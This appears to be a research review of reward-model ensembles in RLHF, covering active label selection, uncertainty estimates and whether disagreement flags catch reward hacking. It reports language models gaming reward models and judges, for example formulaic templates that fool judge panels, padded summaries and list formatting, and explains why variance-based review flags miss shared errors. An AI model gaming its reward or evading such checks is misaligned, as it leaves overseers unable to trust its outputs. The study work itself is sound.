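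For each prompt, Gemini Nano generated 100 responses, and a selection rule chose two of them to compare. A reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro simulated the human rater. One rule, called infomax, selected the pair with the highest variance in predicted preference across the ensemble. Another, double Thompson sampling, drew two ensemble members at random and paired the response that each scored highest. To measure progress, the researchers used the trained reward model to pick the best of 100 responses, which the simulated rater then compared with an ordinary Gemini Nano response.

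Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the performance that random pairs reached with 30,000. Infomax performed very well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it used labels to reduce uncertainty about responses that earlier labels had shown to be poor, whereas double Thompson sampling concentrated on those that might be the best.

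This is strong evidence that ensemble members can share a language model and still provide useful uncertainty estimates. But the program's task was easier than Gleave and Irving's. It could choose from 4,950 possible pairs for each prompt instead of 16 existing comparisons, and it only needed to learn which responses were best. The rater that supplied the labels also judged the results, so learning one of the rater's mistakes would have counted as progress. The rater had matched about 75% of human choices on a set of helpfulness comparisons.

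Double Thompson sampling could also miss a fault that every ensemble member rewards. If all the members overrate confident but false answers, the method may pick two such answers to compare. Labelling one as better would reveal little about the fault they share.

### Recent comparisons of methods

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* tested only a few selection rules. *ActiveUltraFeedback* compared more, including infomax and double Thompson sampling, on responses from 30 language models. The best results came from two new rules that look for pairs with a large difference in quality. One gives each response a range of plausible scores and picks the pair with the largest gap between the top of one range and the bottom of the other. With these rules, *ActiveUltraFeedback* matched or beat earlier ways of building training data with as little as one-sixth of the labels. A language model supplied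 the labels instead of people.

Oh and colleagues, however, used a rule that also favours pairs with a large difference in predicted reward, and found little or no gain over random choice. The responses they compared all came from the model they were training, which may have left less variety to exploit. The clearest exception was a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. Training it on randomly chosen pairs sometimes made its general abilities collapse, and its average benchmark score fell by about 10 points. Active selection prevented this, though it didn't produce responses that the judges preferred more often.

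*RewardUQ* (2026) examined uncertainty estimates without using them to choose comparisons to label. It compared four methods: an ensemble of small networks on a frozen language model, an ensemble of lightly adjusted copies of the whole model, a single model with random parts switched off on each run, and a single model with a statistical estimate of the uncertainty in its final layer. No method was consistently best. The starting model and its size mattered most. Small networks on a frozen model did much better when that model had already learned from about 26 million preference comparisons. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

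*RewardUQ* treats a prediction as confident if the plausible score ranges of the two responses don't overlap. It then combines accuracy and confidence in a ranking score:

$$RS_\alpha = \frac{CT}{T+\alpha F} - \frac{CF}{F+\alpha T}$$

$T$ and $F$ are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, while $CT$ and $CF$ count only the confident ones. The constant $\alpha$ controls how much overall accuracy matters, and the main comparison sets it to 0.2. A high ranking score doesn't guarantee that an uncertainty flag would catch most errors. The counts below come from an invented example in the paper, and the last three rows follow from them if experts review every prediction that isn't confident:

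| | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 40 | 70 |
| Correct but flagged | 60 | 30 |
| Wrong and confident | 2 | 5 |
| Wrong but flagged | 8 | 5 |
| Recall of the flag | 80% | 50% |
| Yield of the flag | 12% | 14% |
| Ranking score | 0.33 | 0.52 |

Both reward models are wrong on 10 of 110 comparisons. B is confident about many more of its correct predictions, so it gets the higher ranking score, and experts would read only 35 comparisons with B instead of 68 with A. But they would never see half of B's errors, compared with a fifth of A's.

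## Five faults that every reward model in an ensemble rewarded

*RewardUQ* measured confident errors on a fixed set of comparisons. In practice, developers train language models to raise a reward model's scores. This training changes the outputs the reward model grades and makes any feature it overrates more common, which researchers call reward hacking, or overoptimisation.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether an ensemble prevents reward hacking. Combining reward models corrected many errors, especially when the members came from separate pretraining runs. But the trained language models still developed five faults that earned high scores from both the ensemble and its members.

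### Twenty-five reward models for each task

The reward models started out as T5, an older Google language model. The researchers pretrained T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five runs at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of training text. For each task and size, the researchers then trained each of the five pretrained models five times, again with different seeds, to make 25 reward models.

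This design allows a comparison between two kinds of five-member ensemble. The members of a finetune ensemble share one pretraining run and differ only in the seed used for finetuning, the later training on the task. Each member of a pretrain ensemble comes from its own pretraining run. Gleave and Irving had suspected that their own ensemble was too uniform because its members shared a pretrained model.

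For two of the three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant, the reward models learned from human choices between two answers. For the third, summarizing news articles, they learned from individually labelled examples to score only whether a summary was factually consistent with its article.

Eisenstein and colleagues used the scores both to keep the highest-scoring of $n$ answers, which is called best-of-n sampling, and to train the language model by reinforcement learning. The training maximises

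$$\text{average reward} - \lambda \times \text{KL}$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the model it started as. A small $\lambda$ lets the language model move a long way from its starting point in search of higher scores.

The researchers then evaluated the results with T5-XXL, a larger reward model with about 11 billion parameters. It was trained on the same data as the ensembles, so it might have shared their errors. They therefore also used Google's PaLM 2, which hadn't been trained on that data, as a judge.

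### Why the scores need a common zero point

The constant offsets that Bradley–Terry training allows in a reward model's scores don't affect which answer to a prompt has the highest mean, because each member's offset adds the same amount to every answer's mean. They can affect which answer has the highest median or minimum. In this invented example, the lower two rows add 10 to model 1's scores and subtract 10 from model 2's:

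| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A, common zero | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Answer B, common zero | −1 | −1 | 1 | −0.33 | −1 |
| Answer A, with offsets | 11 | −9 | −1 | 0.33 | −1 |
| Answer B, with offsets | 9 | −11 | 1 | −0.33 | 1 |

Two of the three models score A higher in both cases. With the offsets, however, B has the higher median, because model 3's score always lies between the other two and is therefore the median. The minimum is always model 2's score. A rule meant to use the whole ensemble would then depend on a single reward model.

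Eisenstein and colleagues added a penalty that addresses this problem by keeping scores centred on zero. The reward models for factual consistency didn't need it, because labels on single examples already fix a zero point. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and describes it as crucial but often overlooked.

### Agreement on ordinary data and divergence on selected outputs

The 25 reward models for each task had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test comparisons. For summarization, the largest models picked the summary that people preferred 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points across models.

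The reward models diverged once one of them had selected the outputs. In one test, a reward model chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, and others then scored its choice. At the largest size, the average summary scored 0.67 before selection. The selecting model gave its winners an average of 2.88, while reward models from the same pretraining run gave them 2.63 and those from other runs gave them 2.35. The improvement measured by models from the same run was therefore almost nine tenths of that measured by the selecting model, and the improvement measured by models from other runs was about three quarters of it.

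Two reward models from different pretraining runs picked the same summary out of 64 only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two from the same run. Reinforcement learning also made the models' rankings differ more, especially when $\lambda$ was low. A variance flag can therefore catch some reward hacking, because when a language model exploits the quirks of one reward model, others will score its outputs lower.

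### What the ensembles corrected

An ensemble can use these differences to avoid outputs that only one member overrates. To measure the benefit, Eisenstein and colleagues calculated a win rate, the share of prompts on which T5-XXL scored the selected output higher than an ordinary output from the starting model. These are the results for best-of-n sampling with the largest reward models, using the mean score of each ensemble:

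| Task | Single reward model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant replies, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Single reward models also did significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks when PaLM 2 was the judge. Pretrain ensembles again did better than finetune ensembles on Reddit summaries, but the two did not differ significantly on assistant replies.

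The source of the members' differences mattered more here than the rule for combining their scores. Taking the minimum score of the pretrain ensemble gave a win rate of 88.3% on Reddit summaries, lower than taking its mean but higher than any finetune ensemble.

The benefit was larger in reinforcement learning, where the language model had more freedom to exploit errors. This table shows T5-XXL's average score for assistant replies when the reward models were of the smallest size:

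| Weight on staying close ($\lambda$) | Single reward model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With the loosest setting in the table, training on one reward model made the replies much worse, as scored by T5-XXL. The finetune ensemble only delayed the decline. The pretrain ensemble did much better, though its score also fell. With larger reward models, the T5-XXL scores showed no such decline for pretrain ensembles.

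The PaLM 2 judge's ratings of replies or summaries fell in more cases as the language model moved further from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues take this to suggest that an evaluator trained on the same preferences as the ensemble can overestimate the results. Adding T5-XXL as a sixth voter might therefore have done little to expose the remaining errors.

### The five faults

On the news summaries, ensembles of either kind barely improved on single reward models. The researchers suspected that every reward model had led training to the same simple strategy, which was to write very short summaries. They then looked by hand for other ways in which the trained language models had drifted from both the starting model and the preference data. They used reward models of the middle size and tracked a simple statistic for each fault during reinforcement learning:

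| Task | Fault | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant replies | Answers formatted as lists | From about 8% in the preference data to about 50% of outputs |
| Reddit summaries | Long summaries | Length doubled |
| Reddit summaries | Copying from the post | Longest overlap with the post doubled |
| News summaries | Short summaries | Length fell rapidly |
| News summaries | Missing numbers | Share of summaries with numbers fell rapidly |

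The faults appeared both when the language model trained on the pretrain ensemble's mean score and when it trained on individual members. The evidence is a little weaker for lists, because the paper gives the figure of about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members. The members may therefore have disagreed more about lists than about the other faults.

The Reddit summaries that people preferred were slightly longer and copied slightly more, and training amplified these small preferences. The preference data showed no overall bias towards lists, which made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies. A team checking for such a bias would have had to look at particular kinds of prompt to find it.

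The two faults in the news summaries are different, because the reward models may have scored these outputs correctly. A summary without numbers can't get a number wrong, so it may well be more consistent with the article. But the score measured only factual consistency. Even a perfect estimate of uncertainty about consistency would not flag such a summary, and an expert checking only consistency would approve it. To find the fault, someone has to ask experts whether the summary is useful.

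It is also unclear how bad the other three faults were, since a longer summary can be a better one and some questions call for a list. Eisenstein and colleagues didn't ask experts to grade the affected outputs. Their evidence is how far the outputs had moved from anything in the preference data, and the judge's finding that quality fell in some of the training runs. They also used fairly permissive settings (for Reddit summaries, the lowest value of $\lambda$ they tried), so a developer who keeps the language model closer to its starting point would probably see less of this behavior.

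### Errors far from the training data

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the shared faults to distance from the training data. Earlier research found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where a small change would reverse a model's prediction, but underestimate it for unfamiliar inputs. Reinforcement learning pushes outputs away from that boundary, into a region where every reward model may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

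Suppose, as an invented example, that the summaries in the training data have 20 to 40 words, and that people slightly prefer the longer ones. Five reward models learn to add 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10 points for every ten extra words. Suppose also that words beyond the fortieth add nothing of value. A summary of 70 words will then score between 2.7 and 3.3 points too high. The average error is 3 points, but the standard deviation across the ensemble is only 0.21. Five reward models could easily differ by that much over an ordinary summary, so a variance flag would not reliably pick out the summary with the large error.

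This account is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it directly. They didn't measure how far the faulty outputs lay from the training examples, or whether that distance predicted the size of the error. If the account is right, the problem also affects other common estimates of uncertainty, including the epistemic neural networks that Dwaracherla and colleagues used. These methods lack distance awareness, the property that uncertainty rises as an output moves away from the training data, whether or not the ensemble's members agree about it.

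### How many faulty outputs a variance flag would catch

The results don't show how many of the faulty outputs a variance flag would have sent to experts, because every member of an ensemble can reward the same feature but by different amounts. For example, if formatting an answer as a list raises five reward models' scores by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 points, the mean rises by 1.5 and the standard deviation of the increases is 0.71, which might be enough to raise a flag. If the increases are 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.6, the mean rises just as much, but the standard deviation is only 0.06.

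Eisenstein and colleagues don't report the spread of scores on the faulty outputs or the share of those outputs that any threshold would select. They show the evasive reply that every member rated favourably, but one reply can't establish a rate. A team could measure the share fairly easily. It could use a short program to detect lists, length and copying, set the threshold to select as many outputs as its experts can read, then count how many of the affected outputs fall above it.

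Chance would also affect the count, because variance estimates from small ensembles are noisy. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that with five members, the standard error is about 71% of the variance.

### A more favourable result with simulated labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They replaced human raters with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It supplied the labels for training much smaller reward models, and its scores also served as the measure of true quality. In some experiments, the researchers reversed a random 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. The five members of each ensemble shared one pretrained model and the same training data, and differed only in their random seeds.

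They compared three ways of combining the scores: taking the mean, taking the minimum, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Taking the minimum protects against an error as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the output. Subtracting the variance lowers an output's score when members disagree about it.

In best-of-n sampling, all three rules improved the final gold score over single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With the minimum or the variance penalty, the gold score never started to fall, even when the program chose from 12,500 answers. In reinforcement learning, these two rules prevented a decline only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

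Coste and colleagues also tracked the ensemble's variance during reinforcement learning. When the language model trained on the mean score, the variance almost tripled with clean labels and rose about 2.5 times with noisy ones. This is encouraging for variance flags, since disagreement rose while the language model was exploiting errors. But these figures are averages over outputs, so they don't show how many bad outputs a threshold would catch.

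With the variance penalty and noisy labels, the variance rose by only about 20%. This is good for training but makes review harder, because a language model that has learned to avoid disagreement triggers disagreement flags less often. Its remaining errors are also more likely to be ones that the ensemble members share.

The labels are the better explanation for the difference between the two studies. More varied ensembles can't be the reason, because Coste and colleagues used the kind that did less well in the T5 experiments. Human choices can lead every reward model to the same error, whereas randomly reversed labels don't, because they don't favour any particular feature. The gold model also defined quality, so learning its mistakes counted as progress, as with Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulated rater.

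Coste and colleagues mainly checked whether the gold score fell, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues also inspected what the language models wrote. The two studies' results are compatible if ensembles remove errors from small models and random noise but leave many errors from human preferences or unfamiliar outputs.

A newer experiment adds little to this. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a language model against three reward models and used exact answers to maths problems as the reference label. Across three training conditions, their measure of damage from reward hacking rose from 31 to 146, while average disagreement rose only from 1.80 to 2.09. Even taken at face value, these figures show that disagreement was a weak signal of the damage. The damage measure is also hard to interpret, and three conditions would fall into the reported order by chance one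 time in six.

### Cheaper ensembles since 2023

The T5 reward models are old and small, so their exact percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But the problem persists. In a 2026 review, Afrin and Shihab conclude that using different seeds or models doesn't guarantee different errors after optimisation. The four newer reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested also strongly preferred structured answers.

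Pretraining every member separately is expensive, so many later designs make members share more. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three small output layers, or heads, on one language model. Reinforcement learning with these heads reached a gold score similar to the one reached with three complete reward models. But the gold score again came from a larger reward model, so the experiment couldn't detect faults that this model shared with the ensemble.

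*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) used ten heads on one Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. The ensemble takes up about 9 gigabytes, compared with roughly 90 for ten separate models. The heads have only 20,480 trainable parameters in total, or 2,048 each. If the shared model represents a true claim and a false one in the same way, each head will give both claims the same score.

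Some other designs allow more variety among ensemble members. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of low-rank adapters, small trainable additions to a model's layers, resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of simple heads. It also describes work that averages the parameters of several reward models into one. Averaging can make scores more reliable, but it leaves no separate members whose disagreement could raise a flag.

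Better rules for combining scores don't solve the problem either. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* shows that the three rules of Coste and colleagues are limits or approximations of one formula. For $K$ reward models with scores $r_1$ to $r_K$, the cautious score is

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{-r_i/\beta}\right)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the degree of caution. The result approaches the mean score as $\beta$ grows large and the minimum score as $\beta$ approaches zero. If the scores are normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$, the result equals the mean minus $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$.

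Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 2 points and the other two give it −1. The mean is 1.4, and with $\beta = 1$ the formula lowers the score to 0.43. If all ten give the answer 2 points, the formula returns 2 for every value of $\beta$, however bad the answer is. The paper therefore stresses that caution is only as useful as the uncertainty estimate behind it.

### Uncertainty that grows with distance

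One of the methods in *RewardUQ* comes closer to the distance awareness that Eisenstein and colleagues recommended. It uses a single head and calculates how uncertain that head's parameters are. If $z$ is the list of numbers with which the language model represents a prompt and response, the uncertainty of the score is

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$$

The matrix $H$ records how much the two responses in each training comparison differed along each direction of $z$, plus a constant. Uncertainty is lower in directions where the training data contained more differences.

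In a simplified case, each feature has its own direction and the constant is 1. If the responses differed by one unit of length in 1,000 comparisons, a unit of length adds about 0.03 to the uncertainty. If they differed in list formatting in only 10 comparisons, a unit of list formatting adds about 0.30. An answer with far more list formatting than the training data would therefore have high uncertainty, even if five separately trained heads gave it similar scores.

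In the same example, the method would miss an excessive reward for length that came from human choices. Responses nearly always differ in length, so the training data would leave the head with little uncertainty about length. In the version that *RewardUQ* tested, $H$ doesn't depend on which response people chose, so if the raters all made the same mistake, the uncertainty would be exactly the same as with correct labels. The method also relies on the language model's representation, so it can't flag a false claim that the model represents much like familiar true ones.

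This method earned the highest ranking score in most of the paper's settings, but it scored below an ensemble of small networks on one of the three training datasets. The paper tested it on fixed pairs of responses and deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so the results don't show whether the method would flag the long summaries and list-formatted replies that the T5 ensembles rewarded.

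## Optimising against several evaluators at once

The T5 experiments showed which faults spread when a language model trains against an ensemble. A milder version of the problem appears whenever a program picks outputs by their scores. The output with the highest average score tends to be one that the ensemble overrates, even if the errors in the average score cancel out across all outputs. The more error the reward models share, the more they overrate that output.

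### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose an ensemble scores 32 equally good answers. Any differences between their average scores come from errors, so the top-scoring answer is the one with the largest upward error. If the errors are normally distributed, the largest of 32 averages about 2.07 standard deviations above zero.

Answers usually differ in quality too, so a high score reflects both quality and error. The table below uses the same kind of model as Afrin and Shihab's simulations. Five reward models score 32 answers, and quality and each reward model's errors are normally distributed with a variance of 1.

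| | Uncorrelated errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Error variance of the average score | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Average error on a random answer | 0 | 0 |
| Average error on the top-scoring answer | 0.38 | 1.23 |
| Average quality of the top-scoring answer | 1.89 | 1.54 |
| Expected disagreement on a random answer | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Expected disagreement on the top-scoring answer | 0.8 | 0.2 |

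With correlated errors, the ensemble picks a worse answer and overrates it by more than three times as much. Disagreement doesn't reveal this, because when errors are normally distributed, the spread of the members' scores around their mean doesn't depend on how high the mean is. Picking the answer with the highest mean therefore leaves disagreement unchanged, and a disagreement flag would be no more likely to catch the overrated answer than to flag a random one.

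Real reward models don't follow this model exactly. When Coste and colleagues trained a language model on an ensemble's mean score, the variance among the members' scores rose a lot, so disagreement can give some warning.

### A limit on the overstatement

Afrin and Shihab prove an upper bound on how much an ensemble overstates the quality of the answer it picks. If the program chooses the best of $K$ candidates, then, leaving out constant offsets,

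$$E[\text{score} - \text{quality}] \le \sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

Here $v$ is an upper limit on the error variance of the mean score. With 32 candidates, the bound is about 1.18 for $v = 0.2$ and 2.35 for $v = 0.8$, the two variances in the table.

The proof is short. Let $z_k$ be the error in the average score of candidate $k$. The main assumption is that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance $v$, in the sense that $E[e^{\lambda z_k}] \le e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$ for every number $\lambda$. For positive $\lambda$, the exponential of the largest error can't exceed the sum of all $K$ exponentials, so

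$$e^{\lambda E[\max z_k]} \le E[e^{\lambda \max z_k}] \le K e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda$ shows that the largest error is at most $\ln K/\lambda + \lambda v/2$ on average. This sum is smallest when $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln K/v}$, which gives the bound. The chosen answer's error can't exceed the largest error, so the bound applies to it too.

The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 32 candidates to 1,024 raises it by only 41%, while going from $v = 0.2$ to $v = 0.8$ doubles it. With $v = 0.8$, the bound passes 1.18 at three candidates.

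The actual overstatement can be much smaller than the bound, as the table shows. It never exceeded 56% of the bound in Afrin and Shihab's simulations, which covered 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of candidates.

The proof requires the errors to average zero over the answers that the generator produces, though the candidates' errors needn't be independent. Measuring the variance of the errors isn't enough to establish the assumption about large errors. If one answer in 1,000 contained a trick that made every reward model overrate it by 5 points, the error variance would rise by only about 0.025, so a team could easily overlook it. A search through 32 answers would include the trick on about 3% of prompts, but a search through 1,000 would include it on about 63%.

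Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to searches that use earlier scores to decide what to try next. The extended bound still requires errors to average zero and large errors to be rare, whatever the search has already found. Reinforcement learning can break this condition because it moves the language model towards outputs that the ensemble overrates on average. The bound therefore doesn't cover the kind of training that produced the five faults.

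### Auditing real ensembles

Afrin and Shihab also tested how much averaging helps with real models. The five judges in their ensemble were trained reward models: three versions of a DeBERTa model from OpenAssistant, one built on Gemma and one on Mistral. SmolLM2, a very small language model with 360 million parameters, wrote up to 32 answers to each of 320 grade-school maths questions. Afrin and Shihab formed all 31 possible ensembles from the five reward models and gave each the same answers to choose from. They used 120 of the questions for the final test, with exact answers as the reference labels.

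With 32 candidates, averaging the reward models' scores did more to correct the scores than to improve the choice of answers. The full ensemble picked a correct answer more often than single reward models did on average, by 0.028 (95% interval 0.003 to 0.058), or about 3 questions in 120. Its scores also overstated the quality of the chosen answers by 0.107 less, on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0.

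No other way of combining the scores selected correct answers more reliably than the plain mean. The mean selected a correct answer on 12 of the 120 test questions. The alternatives, which included taking the minimum, subtracting a penalty for disagreement and using CARE, did so on between 9 and 13 questions, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

The audit is a weak test of ensembles in general because SmolLM2 solved only 3% of the questions. The reported figures imply that 44 of the 120 test questions had at least one correct answer among the 32 candidates. Selecting by the mean gave a wrong answer on 32 of those 44 and a correct one on 12, compared with about 4 correct answers expected from choosing at random. However, the comparisons between rules depend on a handful of questions.

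In a separate audit, Afrin and Shihab estimated that four reward models from three families provided the equivalent of about 1.5 independent votes, which corresponds to an average error correlation of a little over 0.5. Two DeBERTa models provided the equivalent of only about 1.1. Going from one reward model to four reduced the overstatement by 33% with one generator and 46% with another, but it narrowed the quality gap between the chosen answer and the best available one by only 10% and 16%.

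The estimate of 1.5 may be too low because this audit measured errors against a held-out reward model instead of exact answers. If that model misjudges an answer, all four members appear to share an error in the opposite direction. In another test, two held-out reward models' scores for answers to open-ended prompts had a rank correlation of −0.21, so at least one of the models must have been a poor standard.

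### Training a model against four judges

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested what happens when a language model trains for a long time against several judges. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion parameters, on grade-school maths questions. The model wrote six solutions to each question. A judge read each solution and answered "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to "Yes". Training made solutions with above-average rewards more likely. The researchers used the correct answers only to track accuracy.

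At first, with the model acting as its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training with the correct answers. But when the researchers trained far beyond that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and some repeated the final answer many times.

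One question was how much more food a customer must order to reach an 18-dollar minimum. The customer had already ordered 15 dollars' worth, so the correct answer is 3. The model's solution gave 12 as the answer before doing any arithmetic, misstated the cost of the food as 18 dollars, and then calculated 18 − 18 + 12 = 12.

Rentschler and Roberts then used a panel of four judges: the model being trained, Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The last three stayed fixed throughout training. The reward was the average over the panel:

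$$r = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\ln p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that judge $j$ gave to "Yes". The reward rose more smoothly than with one judge, but the outcome was the same. Accuracy improved, then fell while the panel's reward continued to rise. The paper shows this fall as a curve and doesn't state how low accuracy went. According to the researchers, the model had found templates that most of the judges endorsed even though the solutions were wrong.

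The researchers don't report any measure of disagreement, so we don't know whether disagreement gave a warning. The formula suggests that any warning would fade as training continued. The reward reaches its maximum of zero only if every judge is certain the answer is correct. If it rises to −0.05, for example, no judge can give "Yes" a probability below 82%. But the researchers write that "most" judges endorsed the templates, so one judge may have continued to object. A flag for any single dissenting vote might then have caught some wrong solutions that a majority vote would miss.

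The panel was also weaker than its size suggests. One judge was the model being trained, and another, SmolLM3, had already proved exploitable. When SmolLM3 was the only judge, accuracy peaked and then began to decline. A panel of stronger judges might resist exploitation for longer, though the experiment doesn't show that it would do so indefinitely.

Templates are an especially troublesome shared error because they work on many questions. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that tricks tied to a form of answer spread beyond the training set, while those tied to one answer do not. It also describes the opposite error, in which judges doubt the same correct answers. The trained model then learns to refuse to answer, and replacing one judge with a jury doesn't prevent this.

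A small number of reference labels helped much more than extra judges. When Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in 10% of the judge's prompts, accuracy stayed stable through extended training. With 1%, it fell only slightly. This run appears to have used the model as its own judge, not the panel of four. It also relied on exact answers, so it doesn't show how many expert verdicts would be enough for tasks such as summarising or giving medical advice.

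### Penalising disagreement and then using it as a flag

A team might use disagreement twice, first as a penalty during training and then as a flag for expert review. The penalty makes the flag less useful if it mainly removes errors on which the reward models disagree. Take the invented batch of 1,000 outputs from the first section again, and suppose that penalised training then removes 50 of the 60 errors that the flag caught:

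| | Before penalised training | After penalised training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 200 flagged outputs | 60 | 10 |
| Errors among the 800 unflagged outputs | 40 | 40 |
| Recall of the flag | 60% | 20% |
| Yield of the flag | 30% | 5% |
| Yield of a random sample | 10% | 5% |

Training has halved the number of errors, so the penalty was worth using. But the flag now finds no more errors than a random sample would, and the reward models agree on most of the errors that remain. If training also made shared faults more common, recall would be even lower.

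There is good evidence that a penalty keeps disagreement down. Coste and colleagues found this, as did Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, using five low-rank adapters on one language model. They first trained without a penalty, and the spread of an ordinary ensemble's scores rose so quickly that it couldn't separate good outputs from those of an over-optimised model. They then added a term to the reward models' training that pushed the adapters apart. This more varied ensemble's spread rose gradually as the language model moved away from its starting point, which made it a better sign of over-optimisation.

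Training on the varied ensemble's mean score still reduced quality, as measured by a larger reward model. When Zhai and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation from the reward, the spread of the ensemble's scores stayed within a narrow range and quality no longer declined. However, they tested this on a summarisation task where the larger reward model had also supplied the preference labels, as in the experiments by Coste and colleagues, so its scores couldn't reveal errors in those labels.

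Neither experiment measured how many wrong outputs a disagreement flag caught before and after penalised training. The claim that this training weakens the flag is therefore an inference from how the penalty works. That inference also depends on the kind of error. If disagreement and shared error are both high on unfamiliar outputs, a penalty that steers the language model back to familiar ones will reduce both, and the flag may keep more of its recall. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes an item-ranking system that uses such a penalty, but its experiments don't isolate the penalty's effect.

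Experiments that reward agreement between one model's answers provide a rough analogy. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer in 50% of its attempts and the right answer in 40%. Training that rewards the most common answer will usually reward the wrong one, so the model will give it more often. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback loop, and *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under this kind of reward the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not it is correct. A check for variation across repeated calls would have flagged the question before training, but would miss it after nearly every attempt gave the same answer.

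Here the agreement is within one model rather than across several reward models, and optimising for it doesn't always give bad results. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) explains when majority-vote rewards can replace checked answers, though it says the question of when such training works is unsettled.

Another option is to leave disputed outputs out of training instead of penalising them. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical and scientific questions using scores from several judges. Training on a plain average of the scores did no better than training on the best single judge. Their method dropped outputs with high disagreement from each training update and gave more weight to confident judges. It beat each judge used alone on HealthBench and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers.

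This suggests that disagreement can identify unreliable rewards, although the comparison tested both changes together. Unlike a penalty, dropping an output gives the model no direct incentive to avoid disagreement, so a disagreement flag might remain more useful afterwards. But outputs that all the judges overrate stay in the training data, and giving confident judges more weight could reinforce those errors.

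## Nine language-model judges that often make the same mistakes

Dropping the outputs that judges disagree on leaves in place the ones that every judge gets wrong in the same way. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports one panel's votes in enough detail to count these shared errors. Nine judges from seven companies labelled 1,000 items, and their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent voters. Even so, the judges disagreed with each other on about 90% of the items the panel got wrong. Flagging every split vote would have caught those errors, but it would have sent two-thirds of all the items to experts.

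### Sentence pairs and pairs of answers

Most of the study uses natural language inference, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first shows that the second is true, shows that it is false, or leaves the question open. In one pair, the first sentence is a caption describing a woman wearing headphones on a bench, and the second says she is listening to music. Of 100 people who labelled this pair, 93 thought the caption left the question open and 7 thought the second sentence was true.

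The pairs come from ChaosNLI, the collection that Lail used to test a judge's uncertainty. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, built it from SNLI and MNLI, which contain sentence pairs, and AlphaNLI, which uses short stories. From SNLI and MNLI they chose difficult pairs, on which only three of the five original labellers had agreed. They collected 100 new labels for every item in all three sets. About 40% of applicants to label the sentence pairs failed an entry test of five easy pairs. The researchers also mixed easy pairs into the work and blocked anyone who got too many of them wrong, so carelessness probably explains little of the disagreement.

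Kohli's main test used 1,000 MNLI pairs, with equal shares of low, medium and high human disagreement. Two replications used 1,000 items each, one of them with pairs from SNLI, which has simpler sentences. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) explains that people created the SNLI pairs by writing one true, one possible and one false sentence for each photo caption. The other replication used AlphaNLI, which gives the beginning and end of a short story and asks which of two events better explains the ending. For example, if Jenny leaves a window ajar and comes home to a mess, a burglar is a better explanation than a husband who closed the window.

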